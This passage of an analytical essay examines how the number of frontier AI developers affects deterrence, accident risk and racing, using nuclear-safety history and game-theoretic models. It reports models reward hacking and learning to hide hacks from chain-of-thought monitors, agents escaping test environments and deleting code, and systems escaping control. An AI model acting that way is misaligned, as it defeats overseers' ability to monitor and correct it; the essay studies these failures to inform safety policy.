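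Attributing sabotage also becomes harder with more powers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a developer whoever the saboteur is. That is true for a state considering a project, but a state whose project has been sabotaged needs to know whom to punish, and with several suspects it may punish the wrong one or nobody. Covert attacks would therefore be safer for the attacker when there are many AI powers, which strengthens MAIM but also encourages sabotage of projects that threaten no one.

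Coalitions could solve some of these problems. Allies could share intelligence, check one another's warnings and act together, so that no member took all the blame. One proposal, *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, would give an international body control of computing resources and include it in a deterrence regime alongside every participating nation. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as another possibility. Such arrangements require governments to trust one another with the means to cripple their industries. Shifting alliances would also make every threat harder to interpret.

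Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of when one power can defeat the rest before they are ready. They designed it for competing AI systems, but the same timing problem applies to states. The leader succeeds if it can prepare an attack in less time than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. Suppose an attack takes six months to prepare and a defence takes three. If the rival is four months behind, its defence will be ready after seven months, so the leader wins. If the rival is only two months behind, its defence will be ready after five months, in time to meet the attack. Having more developers tends to shorten the lag, which makes a successful attack less likely. But the model leaves out false alarms, and it assumes that the rival will spend its time on a defence, when it might instead strike first.

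Deterrence also depends on the number of companies inside each state. A foreign intelligence agency can watch one national project more easily than a dozen competing developers with offices in several cities. Competing companies also confuse signals between governments. An American president might promise restraint while a chief executive announces plans to automate AI research, and Beijing would have to decide whom to believe. Deterrence between states is therefore easier to manage with a few large, visible projects than with many small ones, provided the governments want to be understood.

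### Where deterrence has no one to restrain

Deterrence can discourage a leader from ordering an attack or starting a reckless project, and MAIM might reduce the risk of losing control of AI if it persuaded governments not to automate research completely. But deterrence can't influence a developer that doesn't know it is about to cause a disaster, and it probably can't restrain an AI system that has escaped human control. A government might still try to shut such a system down by destroying a data centre, but that would be damage control rather than deterrence, and it could fail if copies were running elsewhere.

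Sabotage might even cause accidents. An attacker that secretly corrupts a model's training to make it perform badly can't be sure how the model will fail. The developer might notice only a mediocre score, fix that, and release a system with a more dangerous fault. And because training runs often go wrong without any interference, a nervous government could blame a foreign enemy for a programming error.

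AI systems that act on their own would make blame even harder to assign. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a country should punish if an autonomous swarm with no clear operator attacks it. A system that had escaped from a laboratory might break into foreign computers using tools that resembled those of a known intelligence agency. That agency's government could truthfully deny responsibility, but the victim would have no good reason to believe it.

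## Accidents and the number of developers

Deterrence can't stop a disaster that nobody intended, so each organisation has to meet Sagan's third requirement, preventing accidental or unauthorised use, on its own. Every frontier developer has some chance of failing, so having fewer developers seems safer. How far this is true depends on why careful organisations have accidents and whether different developers' failures are linked.

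### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, built his theory around the accident of 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left two valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through for eight minutes. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel went out. The light going out meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A gauge reading led the operators to believe that the reactor system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

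Each of these faults was small, and the station had safeguards against most of them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that such combinations are bound to occur in systems with two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see at the time. Tight coupling means each step follows quickly and automatically from the last, so nobody has time to step in. Perrow called the results normal accidents because the structure of the system produces them, though they may be rare.

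Perrow also thought that no style of management could cope with both properties at once. A complex system needs people on the spot who can improvise, because head office can't predict the problem, but a tightly coupled system needs strict central control, because local improvisation can set off a chain of failures. He recommended giving up systems that had both properties and could kill very large numbers of people, and he included nuclear weapons and nuclear power among them.

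Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, extends the theory to AI. Companies are adding AI agents to business and infrastructure systems that were already complex, and these agents act without waiting for a person and faster than people can follow. Jackson therefore expects "normal AI accidents" to become a permanent feature of economic life. Agents have already wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information, and only one in five companies in a Deloitte survey had a mature way of governing them. The accidents Jackson has in mind would cost millions or billions of dollars each, far below the level of a catastrophe.

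Those accidents happen to users. Training a model is more loosely coupled, because a developer that notices a problem can pause and go back to a saved copy. Training becomes more tightly coupled as AI systems take over more of the research, because a fault could then pass from one model to its successor before anyone reads the results.

### Organisations that seldom fail

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations do dangerous work every day and almost never have a serious accident. They studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and a nuclear power station to find out what they had in common. On a carrier's deck, for instance, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing.

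This work became high reliability theory. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists its main prescriptions. An organisation should have independent channels for communicating and making decisions, so that if one fails, the others still work. It should let the people closest to a danger respond to it, and train them in a shared safety culture thoroughly enough that head office can trust them to do so. It should also learn from near-misses and rehearse failures it has never had.

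Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that these findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake, so their record is little evidence about systems that don't allow that time. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) also consider Perrow too pessimistic, since engineers can often foresee dangerous interactions and design them out.

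This disagreement affects how much the number of AI developers matters for safety. If the Berkeley group is right, one project with excellent management could bring its chance of an accident close to zero, and so could each of ten. On Perrow's view, good management can reduce the risk only to a limited extent, and the surest way to have fewer accidents is to have fewer dangerous systems.

### Close calls in the American nuclear forces

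In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan set the two theories against each other, drawing on archives that the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as formerly classified. He again used the American forces as his hard case, this time because they had the money, discipline and constant training that safety requires according to high reliability theory. He found a long series of close calls, and in several of them a safeguard contributed to the danger.

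In the 1960s the United States had an early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the radar stopped transmitting, commanders would need to know whether Soviet missiles had destroyed it or a cable had broken. The air force therefore kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby to check. On 21 January 1968 foam cushions near a heating vent in the bomber caught fire. The seven crew members had to bail out, and one died. The plane, carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

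Sagan considered what American commanders would have seen if there had been one. The radar, the bomb detectors and the observing aircraft would all have signaled an attack or gone silent together, as they would in a Soviet first strike. The air force had sent a nuclear-armed aircraft to guard against false alarms, but doing so made a very convincing false alarm possible.

The warning computers provided another example. They sent a constant stream of test messages to the command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same form as a real warning, with zeros for the number of incoming missiles. On 3 June 1980 a 46-cent chip failed and began turning some of the zeros into twos. Screens showed missiles launched from submarines, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert. The fault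 recurred three days later.

Adding safeguards eventually stops helping if each one can also cause an accident. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance each year of developing a dangerous fault. Each safeguard misses one fault in ten, independently of the others, and has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident itself. The yearly risk is 10 per cent with no safeguard, about 1.1 per cent with one and 0.3 per cent with two. A third raises it slightly, to 0.31 per cent, because it removes about 0.09 percentage points of risk and adds 0.1. If the safeguards tend to miss the same faults, most of the benefit of the second disappears too.

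Sagan also found that the armed forces learned less from these events than high reliability theory predicts. Officers had careers and budgets to protect, and could describe a near-disaster as proof that the system had worked. In his view, luck and the good sense of individuals did more to prevent disaster than the system's design.

Sagan's evidence is mixed. The alarm of 1980 ended quickly because the radars and satellites did not share the faulty chip, and the Berkeley group recommends this kind of independent channel. There has also been no accidental nuclear war. Perrow's theory is too easy to reconcile with that record, because it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often. A system with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent will eventually fail, but only after 1,000 years on average. Sagan does show that even an unusually careful organisation can have a risk well above zero without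 knowing it.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose each developer has the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophic accident in a given year, and that one developer's accidents have no connection with another's. The chance that a single developer gets through the year safely is 1 − p. The chance that all n of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2 per cent, the world's yearly risk is 2 per cent with one developer, 5.9 per cent with three and 18.3 per cent with ten. Over a decade, these figures rise to 18.3 per cent, 45.5 per cent and 86.7 per cent, so a year with ten developers is as risky as a decade with one. To keep the world's risk at 2 per cent a year, each of ten developers would have to cut its own risk to 0.2 per cent.

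Nobody knows the true value of p, and 2 per cent is only an illustration. The formula also relies on three assumptions that are doubtful for AI, and each affects what a merger would achieve.

It assumes that all developers are equally careful. Five firms with a 2 per cent risk each have a combined risk of 9.6 per cent a year. A monopolist is safer than the five only if its own risk is below that figure, so a sole developer nearly five times as accident-prone as each of the firms it replaced would leave the world no better off. It also matters which developers drop out. Take nine careful firms with a risk of 1 per cent each and a tenth with a risk of 10 per cent. Together they have a risk of 17.8 per cent. Closing one of the careful firms lowers this to 17 per cent, whereas closing the careless one lowers it to 8.6 per cent. A government that could close only one firm should therefore worry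 more about choosing the right one than about the total number. (Competition may also make every firm less careful, which the formula leaves out.)

The formula also assigns the risk to each organisation, but accidents come from what organisations do. Suppose that each risky experiment has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and that five firms each run four a year. The combined annual risk is 9.5 per cent. If the firms merge and run all 20 experiments, the risk stays the same. If they cut duplicates and run only eight, it falls to 3.9 per cent. But a merged project would have far more chips for each experiment and might use them to build more powerful systems, which could make each experiment more dangerous.

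For the same reason, comparing one developer with five in the same year can mislead. A merged project would reach dangerous systems sooner if it advanced faster, and later if it became slow and bureaucratic. It is fairer to compare the total risk under each arrangement up to a given level of capability. If a merger halves the yearly risk but doubles the length of the dangerous period, the total risk stays about the same.

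Finally, the formula assumes that failures are independent. Frontier developers train similar networks by similar methods, hire from one another and read the same research, so a flaw in a common method could affect all of them. The table keeps each developer's risk at 2 per cent a year and varies how much of that risk comes from a shared flaw.

| Developers | No shared risk | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
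|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.6% | 2.0% |

The more risk the developers share, the less their number matters. Shared flaws make a first accident less likely than the simple formula suggests, but they also make it more likely that no developer will have a sound system when one happens. The chance that three developers all fail in the same year is less than one in 100,000 if their failures are independent, but at least 1 per cent if half the risk is shared.

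Concentration also exposes many users to the same flaw. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, because so many airlines, banks and hospitals used the same product. If one developer supplied the AI for a whole economy, a fault in its model would affect every user at once.

### The same mistake at three companies

A series of training errors gives some idea of how independent the leading developers are. Current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of cheating. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. If a developer's scoring system penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

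Google discovered an accidental penalty of this kind and described its effects in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which examined a past small training run that was not part of any released model. They concern reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, such as changing a test instead of repairing the program that fails it. According to a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose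 from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the scoring system couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the decline in mentions.

Someone who watched only the reasoning during that run would have thought the model was improving. If the 26 per cent rise applies to the number of hacks, silent ones became about four times as common. Operators at Three Mile Island made a similar error when an indicator light led them to believe that an open valve was closed.

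OpenAI had made a similar mistake. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company's scoring systems had been given the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during part of their training, although its own policy forbade this. The company found the error only when it built an automated system to search old training runs. Its tests showed no clear loss in how well the reasoning could reveal misbehaviour, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

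At Anthropic the error was larger and happened more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, reports that the scoring system could see the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same fault had already affected two earlier models, one of which also had a separate, much smaller fault of the same type. Redwood Research estimates that someone could have noticed the main problem in a few hours by reading 100 random samples. If 8 per cent of samples are faulty, the chance of seeing none among 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The same check would have missed the smaller fault about 99 times in 100, because it affected fewer than one sample in 10,000.

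Redwood Research guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. That would be the kind of organisational failure Sagan describes, in which each unit does its own job and nobody sees the whole. If so, merging developers would not obviously help, since a project made of five companies would have even more groups working in parallel.

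None of these errors is known to have caused harm, but three leading developers made nearly the same mistake with the same safeguard. If each company had a 10 per cent chance of making such an error, independently of the others, all three would make it only one time in 1,000. Either the chance is much higher than 10 per cent, or something the companies have in common makes the mistake likely. In both cases, three developers that rely on readable reasoning give less protection than three separate safeguards would.

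The incident also shows how little outsiders can see. Redwood Research, while criticising Anthropic, had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the scoring, but OpenAI then discovered that it had not done so. Publication still did some good, because OpenAI shared its account with Redwood Research in advance and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concludes that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80 per cent of the extra concern the error had caused. The reviewer still worries that training might have taught a model not to mention dangerous aims that it would otherwise have revealed once in 1,000 episodes, and that the company's tests would probably not have detected this.

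More serious accidents have occurred outside training. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026.

How candidly companies describe their own risks is a separate problem. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which the outside evaluator METR also read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Two is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so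 the public wording implied a margin that hardly existed. Sagan's officers described close calls in similarly reassuring terms. Anthropic did, however, give METR the private figures, without which nobody could have found the discrepancy.

### Whether another developer adds a danger or a check

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared technological progress to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, an invention that destroys whoever makes it. Some people who want fewer AI developers apply this comparison to advanced AI, where each new system is a draw and some of the balls are systems that would turn against people. More developers make more draws, even if they don't race and are all equally careful.

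The argument also depends on the claim that a bad system can do more harm than a good one can prevent. People are easy to kill and deaths can't be reversed, and an AI system might gain control by threatening a few key people. If so, a safe system gives its developer little protection when a rival builds a dangerous one three months later. The safe system could remove the danger by helping someone stop all other development, but that would also be a form of concentration.

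Those who favour several developers reply that one good project might make the rest safer. It could find a reliable way to make advanced AI safe and share it, or produce such clear evidence of danger that every developer and government changed course. It could also show that careful development is commercially viable, which would remove the others' excuse for carelessness. If a government picked one of today's leading companies at random and closed the rest, each of these outcomes would become less likely.

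If each project has a 40 per cent chance of solving the safety problem, a single project has a 60 per cent chance of failing. With five independent projects, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one succeeds and a 99 per cent chance that at least one fails. Five projects are therefore much safer than one if a single success protects everyone, but much more dangerous if a single failure ruins everyone.

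For now, one developer's success in making AI safer probably matters more than another's failure. A misbehaving model can do damage today, but companies, governments and other models can still contain it, and evidence about what goes wrong in training is valuable to everyone. A failure could matter more once a single system can cause a catastrophe before anyone responds. And a success helps only if the other developers hear of it and act on it. A company that found a better safety method might keep it secret for commercial reasons, and few outsiders could verify its claims.

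Other developers could also catch a dangerous system directly. Their models might find the flaw in a rival's model, and models of unrelated design are less likely to share a blind spot or to work together against the people who use them. How good would such checks have to be to make up for the extra danger? Suppose each developer has a small chance, f, of producing a fatal system, and each of the others has a chance, c, of exposing it in time. If the checks are independent, the chance that a fatal system gets through is roughly

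n × f × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹.

With one developer, the figure is f. The table shows how large c must be before several developers are safer than one. In the last column, the other developers all use the same methods and miss the same faults, so together they provide only one check.

| Developers | Checks fully independent | Checks that all miss the same faults |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 42% | 67% |
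| 5 | 33% | 80% |
| 10 | 23% | 90% |

If the checks are independent, each added developer makes the test easier to pass, because it adds an inspector as well as a danger, but if the checks all miss the same faults, each added developer makes the test harder to pass. The shared training error suggests that the leading companies' checks miss more of the same faults than one would expect from separate companies.

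Timing weakens rivals' checks further. A rival can test a model once it is on sale, but developers first use their strongest models privately for their own research. If a system escaped control during that period, c would be close to zero for everyone outside the company, and each extra developer would add danger with hardly any protection. Rivals' checks are therefore most useful against faults that appear after release. Protecting against the worst accidents requires someone outside the company to be able to inspect its models before release.

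### Letting competitors look inside

Developers have tried a limited version of this. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept wrong answers rare but made the models less useful. With one exception, both companies' models sometimes agreed too readily with the user. The tests covered only models that were already on sale, and neither company saw how the other had trained them.

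Independent evaluators can see more of a company's internal evidence, but on terms that the company sets. METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, though it removed nothing. METR saw far more internal data for its later study of research acceleration. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. These terms were a real improvement, but a company that can choose its inspector and set the terms of access could also dismiss the inspector and withdraw access.

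The American nuclear power industry went much further after Three Mile Island. Within nine months, the companies that ran the country's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect every plant. Its teams include engineers on loan from other companies, who know from their own work where a plant's staff are likely to hide problems. They visit and grade each plant about every two years. The institute keeps the grades from the public but presents them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. The industry's insurer also considers the institute's findings.

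Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the institute, called his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The companies believed that another meltdown anywhere could close every reactor in the country, so each had a selfish reason to care about safety at the worst plant. Operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator, shut the plant in 1987, and the institute then pressed the owner's board so hard that the company's top executives left.

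Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government tightened its own rules over the same period. Peer inspection also has limits. In 2002, after more than 20 years of mutual inspection, workers at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

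AI companies have part of the same motive, since a catastrophe at one of them would probably bring severe restrictions on all. But most American electricity companies had regional monopolies in the 1980s, so they lost nothing by showing one another how they ran their reactors, whereas an AI company's training methods are its main advantage over its competitors. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence to keep it from other developers, so it is very unlikely to let their engineers inspect its work. An AI institute would probably need its own permanent staff, bound to secrecy, and the backing of a regulator that could close any developer that refused to cooperate.

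Such an arrangement also needs a moderate number of developers. Inspectors could not visit thousands of them, and some would not join. If there were only five or ten, every chief executive would know whose project was the weakest. A sole developer would have no peers that could lend engineers or embarrass it by comparison. A government could still inspect it, but nearly everyone with recent experience of training a frontier model would work there.

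## How the number of rivals changes spending on safety

In the accident formula, each developer has a fixed chance of disaster. But developers choose how careful to be, and a rival close behind is a reason to be less careful. If rivalry has this effect, each new developer adds its own risk of an accident and also makes the others less careful.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

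A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but then the runner-up might win by taking more risk. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to win, and that is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) with probability s. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by undercutting the leader as long as

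s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, so its safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, that chance falls to 40 per cent.

The number of teams matters only because it affects the lead. When n capabilities fall at random between 0 and µ, the average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1). As long as µ is no larger than e, the expected risk of disaster is therefore

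1 − µ/(e(n + 1)),

which is the formula in the paper. With µ and e both equal to 1, it becomes n/(n + 1), or 67 per cent for two teams, 83 per cent for five and 91 per cent for ten.

The formula doesn't cover a team with no rivals, but such a team would choose complete safety, because only rivals give a team a reason to hurry in the model. Going from one team to two therefore adds 67 percentage points of risk, while going from two to ten adds only 24. The model makes a sole developer look much safer than it would be in practice. A real one might hurry to please investors or a government, or might not know how to make its system safe however slowly it worked.

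Knowing more about the rivals makes the race more dangerous in most cases. The table keeps enmity at 1 but doubles µ to 2, which makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners on safety.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. With µ at 3, the same change raises it from 8 per cent to 17 per cent. Extra teams therefore lower the risk mainly in races that are already fairly safe.

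*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster would hurt every firm equally. That is plausible for an extinction-level accident. In a smaller accident, though, the developer might lose only its business. Its shareholders would then do about as badly as if a rival had won, which is what an enmity of 1 means.

### Whether a close rival is worse than a distant one

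In Armstrong and colleagues' full-information case, a smaller lead always means less safety, because the teams each choose once, at the same time, and the highest score is certain to win. Models that relax these assumptions give more varied results.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can each, in every period, use a dangerous technology at once or wait until they understand it better. A state that is behind may catch up during the wait. If the two are only moderately hostile, or one is hopelessly behind, the laggard doesn't gamble on using the technology early, and the risk is lower than in a close race. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes that gamble because it has no other chance of winning. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up.

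They compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those who are level have a fair chance without cheating, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cheating. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that players took more risks when they were behind.

This complicates the case for merging American companies. A merger would end the close races between them, but it might also widen their lead over the Chinese developers, who are some months behind and have a hostile relationship with the leader. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard is most dangerous under roughly these conditions.

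Rivals' knowledge of one another also has mixed effects. In *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply to win. On balance, they find public information less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues' race is as decisive as possible, which helps to explain why openness looks so bad in their model. The AI market so far looks less decisive, since the top position has changed hands repeatedly without driving the other companies out, though a race for superintelligence might be different.

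### When rivals could both hold back

Even between hostile rivals, a race to cut safety isn't inevitable. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less weight to safety. The first country to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x of being first, where x is less than a half.

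When the other country goes slowly, accelerating improves a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so that the left side is 12. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each ends up with 60, though each would have had 70 if both had gone slowly. If c is 20, each country will do what it expects its rival to do. Both going slowly and both accelerating are then stable outcomes, and the countries need to trust each other enough to go slowly.

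The model assumes that once one country is racing, a second racer adds no danger, so racing is always a stable outcome. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In the example, if a second racer increased the cost by more than 12, a country would do better to go slowly even if its rival raced.

In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until one reaches AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain when each round is unlikely to be the last, because a country that breaks an agreement then has longer to suffer the consequences. An agreement to go slowly would therefore be most likely to break down when AGI seemed imminent. Each country also has to be able to see whether the other is keeping the agreement.

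In two other models, the result also depends on the size of the danger. In *Falling Behind*, two players who both develop safely earn 59 each. If only one is safe, the unsafe player earns 121.6 unless there is a disaster, and the safe player earns 5.4. Two unsafe players earn 68 each, again unless there is a disaster. When players must always be safe or always unsafe, the stable outcomes depend on the chance that unsafe play leads to disaster. Below 51.5 per cent, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe. Above 92.1 per cent, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe. In between, both outcomes are stable.

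Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model of two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at its own steady pace. When their AI gets ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race if this risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either behaviour is possible.

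Together these models imply that developers are most likely to race when they think the danger is modest, even if everyone else finds that danger unacceptable. Public evidence of danger could therefore slow a race even if the number of developers stayed the same. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pausing harder to sustain. If companies keep their newest models private until release, as the leading companies do, one can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

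Root's RAND study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic because it lets the United States and China sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in a single round of the game both choose sabotage. Repeating the game, or adding powerful new weapons or the chance to strike first, makes matters worse. The model creates conditions that could support cooperation only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

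### Two, three or five competing labs

All the models in the previous group have two players, so they can't show what happens when a third or fourth joins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the number of labs. In its model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Faster research leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate before dangerous systems arrive. A lab that arrives early has a better chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

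When N labs compete, each takes into account only 1/N of the danger its own speed creates but gets the full benefit of arriving sooner. Adding a lab lowers that share and gives the others one more competitor to take the prize from. In Gan's calibration, a lab with one rival accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the model's measure of cumulative danger by at least 0.05. The threshold rises to 0.083 with three labs and 0.106 with four. If one rule set the same pace for every lab, the delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.0025.

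| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three competing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five competing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger if they all work at the same speed. The increase in the last column therefore comes entirely from labs working faster, and any accidents caused by the extra labs themselves would add to it. If each lab instead carries a fixed danger of its own, labs can slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

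The 75 per cent is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan also set the strength of competition so that three labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model can therefore show only how the risk might change with the number of labs, not how dangerous AI is. Even that comparison is unreliable at the highest level of research spending, where labs put 95 per cent of their computing power into research and the fixed 5 per cent into safety, leaving none for customers. Real companies need customers to pay for their chips, so competition would probably not push their research spending that high.

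### Nuclear plants and vehicle inspections

Studies of other industries have found that competition can improve safety or undermine it. After many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with those that had not been sold. She found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors produced more electricity.

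One likely reason is that safety helps a nuclear plant make money. A reactor that breaks down earns nothing, and an independent company can't raise its prices to recover the loss as a regulated utility often can. The new owners also still answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry's own inspectors. Meltdowns are too rare to compare, so Hausman's data cover fairly common problems and don't show how competition affects the worst accidents.

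Vehicle inspections are a less encouraging example. In many American states, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. Drivers want their cars to pass, and pollution from a car that should have failed mainly harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million inspections at 11,423 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at a higher rate and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

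AI companies face both kinds of incentive. Customers dislike a model that invents facts, deletes files or leaks secrets, and they can switch to another company's. Competition should therefore improve the kinds of safety that customers notice. Some developers also advertise themselves as more careful than the rest, which helps them only if buyers have a choice. A careless developer might lose fewer customers if it had no rivals.

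But few customers can tell whether a model would help a terrorist or escape control during training, and they may prefer one with fewer restrictions. For these dangers, AI companies look more like the garages, because the harm would fall mainly on outsiders. Judging by the reactors, competition can be compatible with safety if an accident is expensive for the reactor's owner and there is a strict inspector. Frontier AI doesn't yet have an inspector with comparable powers.

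### What AI developers do about their rivals

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the 2025 safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the companies to relax their safeguards if rivals do. OpenAI's policy, from April 2025, allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and announce publicly that it was adjusting its requirements.

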